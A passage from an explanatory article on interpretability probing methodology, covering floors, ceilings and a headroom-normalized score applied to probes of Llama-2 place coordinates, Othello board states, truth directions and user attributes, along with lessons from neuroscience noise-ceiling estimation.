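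Garg tested the idea in a setting where both reference points are known exactly. Small transformers took the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect as input, each with its sampling variance, and estimated the effect. The true effect also varied from study to study by an amount not given to the model. To weight the studies properly, the model had to infer this variation from the scatter of the results. The main target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on this variation. The floor used only the sampling variances.

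Garg then switched to smaller, noisier studies. The table shows the largest model.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third because the new data contained less information about the hidden variation. The ceiling fell even further, and the model recovered about the same share of what was still recoverable (the difference between 0.78 and 0.82 is within the variation between training runs). Without a ceiling, both the raw score and conditional probing would have suggested that the representation broke down on unfamiliar data, since the gain over the floor also roughly halved.

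Headroom can shrink because the evidence stops revealing the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling, or because the target stops depending on that quantity, which raises the floor. Here, most of the shrinkage came from the lower ceiling.

Although U stayed stable, the model's prediction error rose twelvefold on the noisier data. On the original data, the error was 1.03 times that of an ideal predictor that knew the hidden variation, and on the noisier data it was 2.08 times. Garg didn't calculate the smallest error possible without that knowledge, so some of the increase could be because the model made worse use of a representation that was still good.

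Garg also warns that an underestimated ceiling inflates U. In the same experiment, when Garg estimated everything with linear predictors, the ceiling on the original data came out at 0.63 instead of 0.82. The linear probe scored 0.60, so U rose to 0.95 even though the model had not changed. If the estimated ceiling falls below the probe's score, U exceeds 1 and the original problem returns. For example, with a floor of 0.20, a probe that scores 0.60 has a U of 0.67 if the ceiling is 0.80, but 1.14 if the ceiling is underestimated at 0.55.

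### Four published claims, with a floor added

Garg then applied the method to four well-known sets of probes. For text, the floor came from a predictor that used no language model and was trained on character sequences, sometimes with words and word pairs. The table shows some of the results, measured by R-squared for places and accuracy for the rest.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
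|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
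| A user's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| A user's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2's activations predict where named places are. Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, presumably because names carry regional clues, but at world scale the probes recover most of what spelling misses. In New York City, Llama-2-7B scored 0.22, below the floor set by spelling alone, and the 70B model's 0.36 was within that floor's margin of error. We can't tell from those scores whether the probes are picking up a mental map of the city or just borough names and numbers in the text.

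In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs, so a model trained on lists of moves must work out the flips to track the board. Garg's floor used which player had placed each disc but ignored flips. It still beat a linear probe for the colours, so the probe's score of 0.74 is no evidence that the model computes flips. A nonlinear probe for the colours scored 0.89 and recovered 45 per cent of the headroom. A linear probe was almost perfect when squares were labelled relative to the player about to move, which is strong evidence that the model tracks the board.

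Marks and Tegmark's truth probes show how much the test set matters. On their two datasets of number comparisons, the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's high score there means little. Those wording cues are useless for judging Spanish–English translations, yet probes trained on the number comparisons still reached 97 per cent on the translations. Surface wording can't explain that result.

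The user-attribute probes of Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations in which language models played users with given attributes. The simulated users wrote in ways that revealed these attributes, so a simple text classifier did as well as the probes. The model may well represent its users, but these scores can't establish that. The headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, which also makes U too unstable to interpret, so Garg compares the raw scores instead.

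Only Othello has a known ceiling, which is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling for the other three claims, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data doesn't contain. Setting their ceilings to 1 can only lower a positive U. A better text classifier might raise their floors, so the current floors may make U too high. The U values for these three claims are therefore approximate, but the comparison between probe and floor doesn't depend on the ceiling.

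### What neuroscience learned about ceilings

Neuroscientists have worked with estimated ceilings for decades. They test models of the brain by how well the models predict recorded responses to images, sounds or films. The same image produces a somewhat different recording each time, and no model that sees only the image can predict the difference. The highest correlation a model could reach is the noise ceiling. If the repeatable part of the response has variance s, the noise has variance v, and researchers average over r repetitions, the ceiling is

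√(s / (s + v/r))

With s = 1 and v = 3, the noise ceiling is 0.76 for 4 repetitions and 0.89 for 12. Garg's ceiling instead depends on how much the input reveals about the target. Noise ceilings apply to probing when labels are unreliable, for instance when human annotators disagree.

Researchers can't observe the repeatable part directly, so they estimate it by comparing repetitions. But models have often scored above the resulting ceilings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the common estimators, checks them on simulated recordings, and finds that the existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings.

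The cause is usually that the repetitions aren't true repetitions. If they come from different people, or from the same person on different days, part of each response is consistent within one recording but not shared with the others. An estimator that relies on agreement between recordings counts this part as noise, although a model fitted separately to each person could predict it. The resulting error shrinks with more repetitions when the responses are averaged, but the standard estimate for single recordings, which correlates each one with the average of the others, stays too low no matter how many there are.

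One popular method predicts a person's responses from those of a growing group of others, then fits an exponential curve to estimate the limit for an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues argue that this curve levels off too quickly and doesn't account for overfitting, which grows as more people's recordings enter the prediction. In data simulated to resemble a study of people watching a television episode, the predictions levelled off far below the true ceiling. The researchers suggest this may be why published scores so often exceed ceilings estimated this way. Their reasoning applies directly to a full probe, whose score also drops when it has too many inputs for its training data.

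The estimated ceiling can also be too high. When recordings are short and signals are weak, the estimated signal variance is sometimes negative, and researchers replace it with zero. This removes the errors on the low side but keeps those on the high side, which raises the average ceiling.

When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. It runs from the raw score, which assumes a ceiling of 1, to the raw score divided by the lower bound. They cap the upper end at 1.

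### Why clipping hides the problem

Applying that cap to every score would hide the only visible sign that the full probe is undertrained, without fixing the undertraining. In the worked example with 3,000 examples and no penalty, a faithfulness of 1.07, which is visibly wrong, would become 1, which looks perfect. The score of 0.94 at 5,000 examples is also inflated, but the cap would leave it unchanged.

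Clipping scores at 1 also biases averages. Suppose five subsets all have a true faithfulness of 1 and noisy estimates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their mean is correctly 1, but clipping the last two estimates lowers it to 0.94. Raising negative scores to zero biases averages upward, which is why Garg keeps slightly negative floors as they are. Capping the end of an interval is harmless by comparison, because the interval already shows that the ceiling is uncertain.

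### What to report

A usable report starts with the raw scores of the small and full probes, the floor, and the values of n, p and k. Garg recommends fixing the target, the simple inputs and the full input before looking at any probe scores. If several floors are defensible, reporting results for each, from the simplest to the richest, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. All test scores should come from data not used to choose features or penalties. The right ceiling depends on which of three questions the researcher is asking.

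**What is present in the representation?** Answering this requires a population score for a stated class of predictors. If the measure is R-squared and there are comfortably more examples than features, adjusted R-squared can estimate the score for both the subset and the whole representation. With fewer examples than features, Kong and Valiant's method can do so if unlabelled text is available for rescaling. For accuracy, their version for yes-or-no labels can estimate the ceiling if the classes are equally common and its other assumptions seem reasonable. If these conditions don't seem to hold, or if the measure is AUC, the best validated probe provides a lower bound on the ceiling, and Maier and colleagues' interval is the safer choice. In the worked example at 1,000 examples, the small probe's score of 0.49 and a lower bound of 0.51 would put faithfulness between 0.49 and 0.96, a wide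 range that includes the true value of 0.83. If the claim is that the network computed something rather than merely copying it from the input, the report also needs Garg's floor and, where possible, U.

If the question is what is easy to read from the representation, the amount of training data matters, and a small probe that beats the full one is a legitimate finding. The ceiling is then the best validated probe at the stated sample size. With 1,000 examples in the worked example, the tuned full probe gets 65 per cent of the way to the ceiling, and the 20-feature probe reaches it. Scores for several values of k (the number of features) and n (the number of training examples) are much more informative than one ratio, because they show whether the small probe's lead would survive a larger training set. Scores for random subsets of k features are also worth reporting, because any k features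 might do as well.

Measuring what a model uses requires intervening on it, so the ceiling is the model's own behaviour, and no probe score can replace it. The floor is the empty circuit under the same ablation. Researchers should report the signed ratio of average scores and the raw difference, and name the ablation. Where the relevant concepts are known, a supervised skyline shows how much the same intervention could achieve with well-chosen features. A ratio above 1 may be accurate, and researchers can explain it by restoring the omitted components in groups to see which ones lower the score.
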